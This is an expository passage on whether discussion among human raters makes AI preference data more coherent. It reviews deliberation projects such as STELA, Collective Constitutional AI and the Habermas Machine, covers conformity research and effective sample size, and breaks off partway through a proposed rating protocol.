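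Three differences may explain why live discussion helped so much in Cicero and not at all in the later experiment. Cicero paired people who disagreed, while the later discussion groups could include people who already had the same answer. Participants in the later experiment had also just read the strongest arguments that two capable AI models could produce, so they probably had little to add. Perhaps most importantly, they could not check who was right because they were not allowed to look anything up, whereas annotators in Cicero's sentence task could cite five written rules, each with a short name. Discussion seems to help when someone in the group has noticed something the others have missed and can show it to them.

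### When there is no right answer

All the gains in accuracy in these experiments were on questions with a right answer, or at least an agreed standard. Some preference data involve such questions, and about a third of the prompts in Padmakumar and colleagues' sample had only one correct answer. If a response to one of these prompts gets a dose or a date wrong, a rater who spots the error can show it to the others, so the experiments are good reason to expect better labels from discussion.

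Guidelines can also create right answers where the facts don't settle the question, such as whether an ambassador has "lived in" the country they represent. Under the guidelines in the sentence task, national officials count as having lived in the country they serve, and ambassadors count as national officials. A developer could likewise make it a rule that a cautious answer beats a complete one whenever the user might be in danger. Discussion would then probably help raters apply the rule correctly, but that would make the data a more accurate record of the developer's preferences, not the raters'.

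It is harder to tell whether discussion improves labels on matters of taste and value. Schaekermann and colleagues could not tell whether it made the sarcasm labels more accurate, because no one had correct labels to compare them with. They could only count how often groups agreed, so a group that had worked out what the reviewer meant would score the same as one that had given in to its most stubborn member.

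A developer could use other measures. Raters might judge the same answers again a month later, to see whether labels given after discussion are more stable. Users who had not taken part could say whether they preferred an assistant trained on labels given after discussion or one trained on labels given alone. Raters could rank three or more answers before and after talking, so that the developer could count cycles. The annotation experiments did none of these things, so we can't assume that their gains in accuracy carry over to preferences.

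The same change in the data can be an improvement in one case and a loss in another. Suppose two raters prefer answer A and one prefers answer B, and after a discussion all three choose A. If B contains a false statement that the third rater had missed, the new data are better. But if A and B are jokes, the original split may have accurately reflected differences in what people find funny, and a reward model trained on the new data will learn that everyone prefers A.

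Schaekermann and colleagues suggest matching annotators' incentives to the type of task. When a task has one correct answer, the incentives should discourage stubbornness. When it is subjective, they should encourage annotators to defend their own reading and change it only for certain reasons, such as when someone points out a false assumption or a logical mistake.

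## Has deliberation been tried on the preferences that shape language models?

A direct test would have some raters judge model answers alone and others judge the same answers after discussing them, then train a reward model on each set of judgements and compare the models. Nobody appears to have published such a test, though several projects have carried out parts of it. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no full test. One looked for reward models trained on both kinds of judgement, and the other for studies since June 2025 in which groups discuss model answers before rating them. The searches were not exhaustive, and a company could have run the test privately.

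### Rating the same answers before and after a discussion

The closest attempt is *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study that recruited 44 people in the United States from four groups with a history of marginalisation: women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Everyone first spent about half an hour alone, rating six to nine short chatbot conversations for appropriateness on a seven-point scale and giving reasons. They then met online in eight discussion groups of four to six, where a moderator asked them to explain their ratings and respond to one another. After discussing each conversation, they rated it again without seeing one another's ratings.

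This meets the definition of deliberation used here, and its pace was closer to that of rating work than to that of a weekend-long poll. Each session lasted 90 minutes, so a group had at most 10 to 15 minutes per conversation.

The researchers chose borderline conversations so that participants would have something to argue about. In one, a chatbot explained the shortage of African Americans in technology by pointing to unequal access to computers and the internet. A participant called this partly correct but said it ignored the poorer services that states provide to black schools. Another rater could easily have missed that omission and might have lowered their rating after hearing about it.

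The article does not report how the ratings changed. Bergman and colleagues were more interested in the participants' reasons. Two of the researchers turned participants' comments into 38 rules for chatbots, including one against assuming anything about users that they haven't stated. Four outside experts checked the rules against the comments. The researchers did not train a model on the rules or the ratings.

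The ratings could show whether members of a group moved closer together, but not why, because no comparison group rated the conversations twice without talking. They also couldn't reveal a majority cycle, since participants had no alternative answers to rank.

The STELA rules differ from those that developers had written. Bergman and colleagues sorted each set of rules into categories, and impartiality made up 21 per cent of the STELA classifications, compared with 4 per cent for DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot and none for Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama 2. This difference can't be attributed to discussion, because the participants had different backgrounds from the developers and the researchers had picked conversations that touched on prejudice against the participants' own groups.

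### Agreeing on what to judge

STELA's participants used a scale the researchers had chosen. Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, let people work out their own criteria. Two groups, one of MIT students and one of professionals from India, chatted with an AI history tutor. Working alone, they labelled its answers with whatever qualities they noticed. Each group then met to agree on which qualities mattered most.

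The labels reveal many standards that an ordinary preference vote can hide. The MIT participants' labels for one answer about Thanksgiving included "factual", "dry", "incomplete" and "racially biased". Both groups often used the word "bias", but a developer who only counted the labels would have missed that they were concerned with different kinds. The Indian participants focused mainly on religious and colonial bias, and the MIT participants on race and cultural framing.

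Participants debated whether accuracy and citations were one quality or two. They also distinguished which qualities matter from how much of each they wanted. This resembles List's distinction between meta-agreement and substantive agreement.

The pilot did not test whether people who had agreed on qualities then ranked answers more coherently. Soni and colleagues suggest training one model on the groups' chosen qualities and another on ordinary data, then asking people from the same community which model they prefer. Even a complete list of qualities would not rule out preference cycles, since raters could still weight the qualities differently.

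### Voting on principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many human judgements with AI ones. People write a list of principles, called a constitution. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, an AI model then receives a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and its probability of choosing each answer becomes training data for a reward model. A single principle can therefore affect a huge number of comparisons that its author never sees.

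In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to supply the principles. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, though all had to be somewhat familiar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They could respond to a statement only by voting on it or writing another, which limited how far they could exchange reasons.

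Simple majority voting on separate statements can produce a contradiction that resembles a majority cycle. Suppose the three painkiller raters vote on these statements.

| Statement | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never give information that could help someone harm themselves | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Figures for a dangerous dose could help someone harm themselves | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
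| Give figures for a dangerous dose when a user asks | Disagree | Agree | Agree |

Each rater is consistent, but a majority accepts all three statements, which cannot all be followed.

Huang and colleagues used a stricter rule called group-aware consensus. An algorithm sorted participants by voting pattern into two groups, of 708 and 386 people. A statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the other. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one agree, the statement has the support of 76 per cent of all participants but scores only 0.38. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other would score 0.72 and just miss it.

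The cut-off also limits contradictions among the principles. A statement reaches it only if at least 72.3 per cent of each group supports it. If everyone had voted on every statement, at most 27.7 per cent could have rejected any one principle, so at least 16.9 per cent would have accepted any three together. A consistent person could then accept any three of the principles, although four or more could still contradict one another.

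Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did about as well as the other on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively instead of refusing to discuss them. Public input can evidently change how a model behaves. But the researchers had no direct measure of how well a model followed its principles, and they did not compare the public's principles with ones that members of the public had discussed.

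### Separating goals from predictions

When people vote on a principle or an answer, they may be expressing a prediction as well as a preference. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who wants a user in a health crisis to survive and chooses the answer she thinks will help most. If she is wrong about medicine, her vote misrepresents what she wants and may make her seem to disagree with someone who has the same goal.

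Konya and colleagues asked the public about goals and experts about how to achieve them, using prompts about mental health. About 300 members of the public took part in an online dialogue, and GPT-4 turned the statements with the broadest support into draft goals. Seven mental health experts revised these over two hours of discussion, and another 300 or so members of the public voted on the result. The experts then helped write rules for achieving the goals, between 9 and 27 for each of three types of prompt.

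An AI grader scored answers on each rule from −1 to 1. An answer's total was a weighted average of these scores, with more weight on rules that more experts thought would serve the objectives. Across 65 answers, the totals correlated at 0.841 with the experts' own assessments. The researchers propose using the scores to train a model but did not do so.

Between 96 and 98 per cent of the public supported each set of objectives. A mental health policy from an earlier, similar process had 76 per cent support, and Konya and colleagues suspect that people agree more easily on objectives than on policies. That sounds right, although the two exercises differed in other ways. Broad objectives may also be popular because they leave other people to make the hard choices.

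The grader gives each answer a single total, so its rankings cannot form a cycle. This coherence comes from the scoring formula and the experts' weights. It doesn't mean the public agrees on what to do when two rules conflict.

### Statements that a group can endorse

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, comes closer to training a reward model on deliberated preferences. Tessler, Chadwick and colleagues (2024) tested it on social and political questions in experiments with 5,734 participants. Each group member writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. Members critique the winning draft, and the system produces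 and ranks revised versions.

Participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) puts the share at more than 56 per cent. Participants' views also often moved closer together, but this alone does not show whose reasons, if anyone's, persuaded them.

The Habermas Machine predicts each person's ranking of the statements separately and then holds an explicit vote, whereas a standard reward model would give each statement one score for everybody. If the predicted rankings contain a majority cycle, the developer can see it, even though the voting rule will still produce a winner.

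It is still not the missing test. The reward model learned from people's rankings of group statements and was used to improve the mediator, not a general chatbot. Group members exchanged reasons only in writing, through the mediator's drafts, and there was no second reward model trained on rankings from people who had not exchanged reasons this way. An earlier project, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, at least checked whether raters were consistent with themselves.

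Zaghouani also summarises the worry of several critics that optimising for agreement will produce a shallow consensus and ignore conflicts of value. This is a practical problem for preference data because, if vague statements attract the most support, the data would look coherent but a reward model trained on it may learn to favour vagueness.

### What AI companies have asked the public

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a Deliberative Poll on chatbots, run with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed questions such as whether chatbots should seem human, use emotional cues or take part in romantic relationships with users. Participants rated policy proposals before and after deliberating, and a further 1,108 people completed both surveys without deliberating.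 This design is much stronger than STELA's for measuring changes of opinion, but participants judged policies, not chatbot answers.

In 2025 OpenAI published a survey in which more than 1,000 people, working alone, ranked several answers to the same prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI used the results to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A developer would need rankings of this kind to count majority cycles, so repeating the survey with a discussion before the final ranking would be informative.

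So far, the projects in which people talked to each other directly have not led to a published model. The projects that did train a model relied on votes or an AI intermediary.

| Project | Who took part | Exchange of reasons | What came out of it | Model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELA | 44 people from four marginalised groups | Live discussion | Ratings, and rules written by researchers | No |
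| CALMA | MIT students and Indian professionals | Live discussion | Qualities to judge answers by | No |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Votes and new statements only | Principles | Yes, a chatbot |
| Chain of Alignment | About 600 US residents and 7 experts | Live discussion among the experts | Objectives and rules | No |
| Habermas Machine | 5,734 people | Written, through an AI mediator | Rankings and group statements | Yes, the mediator |
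| Meta's forum | 1,545 people in four countries | Live discussion | Ratings of policies | None known |
| OpenAI's survey | More than 1,000 people | None | Rankings with explanations | None known |

### What happens when a developer discards disagreement?

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, November 2025) may seem to show that agreement makes preference data worse. In its experiment, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers on five qualities, using a five-point scale. On average across those qualities, raters disagreed about 85 per cent of the answers.

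The researchers processed the toxicity ratings in five ways. They then trained seven fairly small language models on each version, using direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of the ratings | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
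| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating cut toxicity by about 53 per cent more than majority voting did, and by about six times as much as full consensus did. But the "consensus" in this experiment involved no discussion. People rated answers alone, and the researchers then deleted every answer on which the ratings differed. The experiment therefore tested the effect of discarding disagreement, but not the effect of having raters discuss it.

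Deleting answers also left much less data to learn from. If raters disagreed about 85 per cent of answers, only around 260 of the 1,761 would have remained, and these were probably the most obvious cases. Discussing the difficult answers instead would have kept them in the dataset, perhaps with better-informed ratings.

The result for majority voting is also less informative than it looks. Three people using a five-point scale will often choose three different points, and two people who disagree always tie. The researchers broke ties at random, so majority voting often meant picking one of the raters' answers at random, which may explain why the two methods performed so similarly.

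Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it also reduces each answer's ratings to a single label. The benefit may therefore have come more from information about how toxic people found an answer than from a record of who disagreed. Lower toxicity is an incomplete measure of success, because a model could achieve it by being bland.

Choosing raters with similar backgrounds would not have removed the disagreement. Among raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only between 0.33 and 0.44.

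These results matter most when a developer decides which judgements to keep after a discussion. Keeping every rater's final judgement preserves any remaining disagreement in the data. A developer who keeps only the cases that ended in agreement applies much the same filter as Ali and colleagues, and may lose the cases a model could learn most from.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe discussion as one of several ways to resolve conflicting labels into one. They consider resolving labels suitable when there is a true label to find, but want to preserve disagreement when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. The two aims are compatible if raters discuss an answer and then record separate judgements.

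### Should raters discuss answers or principles?

When people discuss a particular answer, they can point to specific problems, such as a wrong dose or an unwarranted assumption, and the discussion can directly change how they rank the answers to that prompt. It could therefore remove a majority cycle, as described earlier. But each discussion covers only one prompt, and different panels may settle on different standards.

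A written principle can apply to thousands of answers and does not change with a rater's mood. People who agree on one have at least part of a shared dimension. But they can still disagree about answers. All three painkiller raters might accept that an assistant should be helpful and avoid harm, then return to their original rankings because they interpret or balance those aims differently. Bergman and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters given overly general rules had to interpret them on their own, and often disagreed.

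Even principles that everyone accepts can produce a cycle. In the earlier example, three answers rank XZY on accuracy, YXZ on tone and ZYX on brevity. If the public unanimously adopts all three qualities as principles, and an AI model draws one at random for each comparison, it will prefer Y to X, X to Z, and Z to Y, each two-thirds of the time. The reward model is then trained on the same cycle that the three raters produced.

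To avoid this, people have to agree on priorities as well as principles. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes how patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. After many rounds of feedback, they arrived at a formula that weighs ten variables. The formula was widely praised, but developing it took 20 years.

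Detailed rules can settle priorities faster, but the resulting labels may no longer reflect what people think. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers pushed their annotators so hard to agree that a home-video comedy show ended up in the same category as a crime series full of fights. The labels were coherent, but few viewers would have accepted them.

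AI models that apply principles could also confer before judging, although the evidence that this helps is mixed. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that discussion among small, inexpensive models improved their judgement more than pooling alone did, provided the models came from different families. But Zaghouani cites a 2025 benchmark in which selecting the best of several AI answers did six times as well as the best deliberation procedure. Neither result shows that AI models would apply a principle as the people who chose it intended.

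The most promising approach is probably to combine the two. A panel could discuss a few difficult answers, write down the principles and priorities behind its verdicts, and then judge new answers without looking at what it had written. If the written principles predicted those judgements, a developer could apply them more widely with some confidence. If they didn't, the panel would know which cases to discuss next. STELA went from answers to rules, but its experts checked the rules only against what participants had said, not against how participants would judge new answers.

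## How much of the change is conformity or persuasion?

As the simulated discussions showed, imitation alone can make a group's rankings more coherent. If Raters 2 and 3 both adopt Rater 1's ranking of the painkiller answers, the majority cycle disappears, whether Rater 1 gave them a good reason or just sounded confident.

Nobody appears to have measured how much of the change in raters' preferences comes from reasons and how much from social pressure. Experiments on other kinds of judgement suggest that pressure matters a great deal when one person faces a united group, and much less in a well-run Deliberative Poll.

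### One person against a united group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups to say aloud which of three lines matched a reference line. All but one member of each group were actors, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants answered incorrectly on 36.8 per cent of those trials. Franzen and Mader ran their own version with 210 people in Switzerland and five actors per group. They found an error rate of 33 per cent, or 25 per cent when participants earned money for correct answers. On political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, the conformity rate was 38 per cent.

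Payment may not reduce conformity on harder judgements. Franzen and Mader describe a small earlier experiment in which money halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one. Comparing two long answers about medicine is difficult, so a bonus for accuracy could lead raters to rely on one another more.

Asch's actors gave no reasons, so following them was plainly conformity. A real discussion mixes pressure with arguments. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, tried to separate the two. They asked students at Penn State whether the university was right to fire its football coach, Joe Paterno, after a child-abuse scandal. In the control group, 24 students read a fact sheet and a summary of the arguments against their own view, and 8 per cent of them changed sides. Another 34 students read the fact sheet and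 then discussed the question for at least half an hour with two to four actors, who all took the opposite side. On a secret ballot afterwards, 38 per cent of this group had changed sides.

The 30-point gap reflects more than pressure, because the actors could also answer each student's objections, which a written summary can't do. The sample was also tiny, and 16 of the students in the discussion group came from a pilot without random assignment. Without them, the difference is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10).

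Mallinson and Hatemi also compared what students said aloud with what they wrote on the ballot. A third changed their answer in both places, 10 per cent changed it only aloud, and 10 per cent changed it only on the ballot. (These percentages seem to cover 30 of the 34 students.) Using a private final judgement would keep changes made only aloud out of the data, but it would not catch students who gave in to pressure and came to believe their new answer. Afterwards, 47 per cent volunteered that they had felt pressured or intimidated. The number of opponents made no detectable difference, so a lone dissenter on a panel of three may be in much the same position as one facing four people.

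### Seeing other people's answers

People can influence each other without a conversation. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 people estimate the answers to factual questions and revise their estimates after seeing other people's. The estimates moved closer together and people became more confident, but the group's collective error did not shrink.

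Lorenz and colleagues also found that the truth tended to end up near the edge of the narrower range of estimates. Suppose five people estimate that a town has between 20,000 and 90,000 residents, and the real figure is 70,000. If they see each other's numbers and converge on 35,000 to 50,000, an outsider would reasonably think they knew the answer. A developer could make the same mistake with a panel of raters who agree and report high confidence.

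Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that influence can also make a group more accurate. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network in which one person had far more connections than the rest, or a control condition. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal. Communication improved the group's estimates in decentralised networks and made them worse in centralised ones, according to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*

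Influence can make a group's average more accurate if people who start near the truth move less than the others. Suppose a meal contains 300 calories and two people guess 300 and 500, for an average of 400. If the first person keeps their guess and the second moves to 400, the average improves to 350. If the first person defers to the second instead, the average moves towards 500.

The starting estimates also matter, according to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022), which reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. If four people guess 10, 10, 50 and 50 and the truth is 30, their average is exactly right, and following any one of them would give a wrong answer. If they guess 20, 20, 20 and 100 and the truth is 20, the average is 40, but following one person chosen at random would give the right answer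 three times out of four.

A panel in which one rater does most of the talking is a centralised network, so these results are a reason to worry about confident raters. But the possible benefit applies only to questions that have a correct answer.

### When like-minded people talk

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which researchers call group polarisation. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), 63 people in Colorado discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, became more liberal on all three issues, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, became more conservative. Members of each group came to agree more with each other, while the gap between the two cities grew.

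A developer who checked each panel separately would find this pattern hard to spot in preference data. For example, nine raters in three like-minded panels might judge the same three answers. In the first panel, two raters rank them ABC and one ranks them CBA. In the second, two choose BCA and one ACB, and in the third, two choose CAB and one BAC. Their pooled votes form a cycle in which each majority is five to four. If each dissenter then adopts the ranking of the other two members, every panel becomes unanimous, but each majority in the pooled cycle grows to six to three.

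Private ballots don't prevent polarisation. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even people's anonymous statements became more extreme and more alike. People who polarise may still be responding sensibly to the reasons they hear, but those reasons can be one-sided, since liberals talking to liberals will mostly hear liberal arguments. The definition of deliberation used here therefore requires balanced information.

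Sunstein (2000), one of the main critics of deliberation on these grounds, accepts that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise. He attributes this to the setting, including materials that present competing claims about each issue.

### What happened in 2,601 group discussions

The largest test of these worries is by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*. They used 21 Deliberative Polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gave 2,601 cases. They put attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured three kinds of change:

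- **Homogenisation** is the fall in the standard deviation of a group's attitudes, so it is positive when members become more alike.
- **Polarisation** is the movement of the group's average towards whichever end of the scale it was already nearer.
- **Domination** is the movement of the group's average towards the starting average of its socially advantaged members, meaning men, the better educated or the better off.

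If people mainly wanted approval, all three effects should be common and large. Groups became more alike in 59.5 per cent of cases, but the standard deviation fell by only 0.013 on average. They polarised in 45.4 per cent of cases, and the average movement was 0.022 towards the middle. Groups moved towards their advantaged members in 44.7 to 48.5 per cent of cases, depending on the measure of advantage. The advantaged members moved slightly further towards the disadvantaged ones than the other way round.

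These results are strong evidence against wholesale copying. If everyone in a group copied one member, the standard deviation would fall to zero. For a group that started at 0.245, which Luskin and colleagues treat as middling, that fall would be nearly twenty times the average fall they observed. Participants still changed their answers by an average of 0.203, about a fifth of the scale.

The results are weaker evidence that reasons caused the changes. Luskin and colleagues argue that weighing the merits should produce polarisation in roughly half of cases and its opposite in the rest. But random changes in people's answers would produce the same split, and such changes are common when people judge the same thing twice. The domination measure would also not detect a group following its most talkative member, unless that person was male, educated or rich.

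It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other kinds of discussion. The polls' organizers assign people to groups at random, discourage votes during the discussion and do not ask anyone to reach agreement. Luskin and colleagues think other formats sometimes show more conformity because they lack these features, although they did not test the features separately. A ten-minute chat among raters might have none of them.

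### Two raters against one

The most relevant test for small annotation groups comes from Schaekermann and colleagues, who studied groups of three that began split two against one. Across 136 cases, the groups settled on the majority's label about as often as they didn't (p = 0.44). If dissenters had simply given in, most groups should have settled on that label. The test statistic implies a split of 73 to 63, but the article doesn't report which outcome was more common.

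Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that their procedure discourages groupthink, but their test is weak evidence for this. The cases that did not go the majority's way include all those in which the group never agreed. If 63 groups adopted the majority's label, 13 adopted the dissenter's and 60 remained divided, the test would give the same result, even though the majority prevailed in 83 per cent of the groups that agreed. An even split is also the wrong benchmark, because if two people are more likely to be right than one, good arguments should favour the majority more than half the time.

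The same experiment also produced better evidence against conformity. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of reaching agreement were about half as high in groups split two to one as in pairs with opposing views. If people changed their views mainly because they were outnumbered, the groups with a lone dissenter should have agreed more often than the pairs. The researchers suggest that three people are simply harder to coordinate than two. The comparison is also imperfect because the pairs were groups of three that had lost a member.

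The finding about participation is more awkward for anyone who wants to prevent domination, because groups whose members wrote similar amounts agreed less often and, when they did agree, were less often right. Schaekermann and colleagues divided the quietest member's word count by the most talkative member's. Moving from 0 to 1 on this ratio reduced the odds of agreement by a factor of about 4, and the odds that an agreed label was correct by a factor of about 30. The second estimate is extremely uncertain, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a factor of several hundred.

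Reverse causation may explain part of the first result, because a group that can't agree keeps arguing and everyone writes a lot. The second result is harder to explain that way, since it covers only groups that agreed.

### When the facilitator is an AI

An AI facilitator could draw out quiet raters at little cost, but it also adds another source of influence. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested one on 138 groups of three who had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person saw some facts that the others did not, and each person's own facts pointed to a different candidate. The group could identify the best candidate only by combining these facts. The facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. It did not know which candidate was best. It wrote to everyone together in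 some groups and to each member privately in others.

All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6 per cent of groups without a facilitator, compared with 56.5 per cent of groups with either kind of facilitator. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, so a facilitator could improve the score just by getting more groups to agree. The increase therefore doesn't by itself show that reasons, rather than pressure, changed members' votes. The paper's odds ratios imply the following numbers of unanimous groups, out of 46 in each condition.

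| Facilitator | Unanimous groups | Right | Wrong | Share of unanimous groups that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Private messages | 37 | 26 | 11 | 70% |
| Messages to the whole group | 38 | 26 | 12 | 68% |

Most of the gain therefore came from more groups agreeing, and groups that agreed were only slightly more likely to be right. The facilitator may still have helped people reason, because the additional groups that agreed might have found the task hardest. Groups with a shared facilitator also revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without one. With private messages, the average was 1.9, which was not a statistically significant increase. For preference data, where there may be no best candidate, a rise in unanimity from 50 to about 80 per cent could remove a lot of real disagreement.

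In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied a task with no right answer. Groups of three divided a real donation budget among charities after five-minute text discussions. In the larger of two experiments, with 675 people, an AI facilitator did not significantly increase agreement. Agreement was already high without one, which left little room for an increase.

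The facilitator did change where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one style of facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with another. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers looked at nine charities, so some differences could be due to chance. They think the facilitator gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them in its summaries. If so, a facilitator can steer a group without offering an opinion, and checking only for coherence would not reveal that influence.

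Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before. In the smaller experiment, a facilitator running on GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote about 100.

Evidence from one-to-one conversations is mixed. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people's opinions shifted after they spoke with a language model, even when the model had no instructions to persuade them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), an ordinary conversation with a chatbot had no statistically significant effect on people's opinions, but the chatbot's responses shifted a lot towards those opinions. A facilitator that shifted in this way might repeat the views of whoever wrote most, though neither experiment tested groups.

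### The price of lost independence

Whether raters influence each other through reasons or through pressure, their judgements stop being independent, so a given number of raters provides less information about everyone else. Survey statisticians handle this with a formula for the effective sample size:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of raters and m is the size of each group. The correlation r measures how much more alike judgements are within a group than between groups. It is 0 if there is no difference and 1 if members of a group always give identical answers.

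The formula comes from the variance of an average. Let v be the variance of one rater's judgement. The sum of a group's m judgements has variance mv from the individual raters, plus m(m − 1)rv because each pair of raters tends to err in the same direction, for a total of mv(1 + (m − 1)r). Adding this up over all n/m groups and dividing by n² gives the variance of the overall average, v(1 + (m − 1)r)/n. For independent raters it would be v/n, so the effective number of raters is n divided by 1 + (m − 1)r.

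With r = 0.3, 300 raters in groups of three carry as much information as about 188 independent raters. On a question that splits people evenly, the margin of error grows from 5.7 to 7.2 percentage points. A developer would need 480 raters to restore the original precision, and more if the groups were larger.

| Correlation within groups | Groups of 3 | Groups of 5 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
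| 0.1 | 250 | 214 | 158 |
| 0.3 | 188 | 136 | 81 |
| 0.6 | 136 | 88 | 47 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 30 |

*Effective number of independent raters when 300 raters take part.*

By the same arithmetic, three final judgements from a single panel are worth about 1.9 independent ones at r = 0.3. Training a reward model on them as three separate records will therefore give a unanimous panel too much weight. Parisi and colleagues avoided a similar error by treating each group of three, rather than each person, as the independent unit when they calculated how many groups they needed.

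Deliberation can improve the data even when it lowers the effective sample size, because the formula measures precision but not bias. If nearly all of 300 independent raters overlook a wrong dose, their average is a precise estimate of a mistaken preference. If the raters discuss the answer in groups, and one member in many of the groups spots the error and tells the others, r goes up and the data get better. A high r therefore doesn't show conformity by itself, and a developer needs to know why the ratings within a group became similar.

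### Signs of reasons and signs of pressure

Developers want raters to be persuaded by learning something relevant, such as a fact about the drug or a sentence in the answer that they had skipped. The effect can be large. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that in one deliberation organised by Fishkin, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Many had worried about taxes and crime, and the discussion covered evidence that these immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. Learning those facts could plausibly explain the shift, though the percentages alone could equally reflect a wish to seem reasonable in mixed company.

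Several observations could help tell the two apart when raters discuss model answers.

| What to look at | Suggests reasons | Suggests pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's explanation | Names a fact or detail missing from the first explanation | Refers to what the others thought, or gives no new reason |
| The private judgement | Matches what the rater said in the discussion | Returns to the rater's first choice |
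| The same comparison weeks later | The new verdict lasts | The old verdict comes back |
| New answers with the same flaw | The rater notices the flaw alone | The rater misses it again |
| Who moved | People move towards whoever had the evidence, even a minority of one | People move towards the majority, the first speaker or the most talkative |

No single sign is conclusive. Raters can invent a reason after giving in, and those who have come to believe the majority's view will repeat it in private. The test with new answers is probably the hardest to pass by conforming, because the rater has nobody to follow.

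Raters can also change their minds for bad reasons. A rater who claims to be a pharmacist and states the wrong dose may convince the whole panel, and the new verdict could pass every test in the table. Only checking the claim would reveal the error. Such persuasion is as unwelcome as conformity, and its effects may last longer because people believe they have learned something.

Deferring to other people is sometimes sensible. A rater who learns that two colleagues prefer the other answer might reasonably suspect that they noticed an error, and check for it. If the rater finds the error, there is a reason for the change. A rater who switches without checking only repeats the colleagues' judgement, so the developer counts it twice. When raters compare two jokes, there is no error to find, but a colleague may point out a pun that the rater missed. If the rater then finds the joke funny, the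 rater's own preference has changed, but a rater who picks it because the others laughed is only reporting the others' preference.

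## How would a deliberative protocol be run and tested, and what would it cost?

Adding deliberation to preference collection would leave most of the work as it is. Raters would still judge answers alone first. Small groups would then discuss the disputed prompts, and each rater would give a second judgement in private. At the pay rates in the 2018 experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, discussing a fifth of the prompts would double the cost of the data, and discussing all of them would multiply it by six. Nobody knows whether deliberation would make preferences more coherent, but an experiment to test this would be affordable.

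### The protocol in order

A reasonable protocol, which borrows heavily from that experiment, has six steps:

1. Each rater privately ranks three or more answers to a prompt, writes a sentence or two of reasons, and states how sure they are.
2. The developer selects the prompts on which raters firmly disagree, plus a small random sample of the others.
3. Raters who ranked the answers differently form groups of three.
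4. The group members exchange reasons in writing, with any facts they need in front of them.
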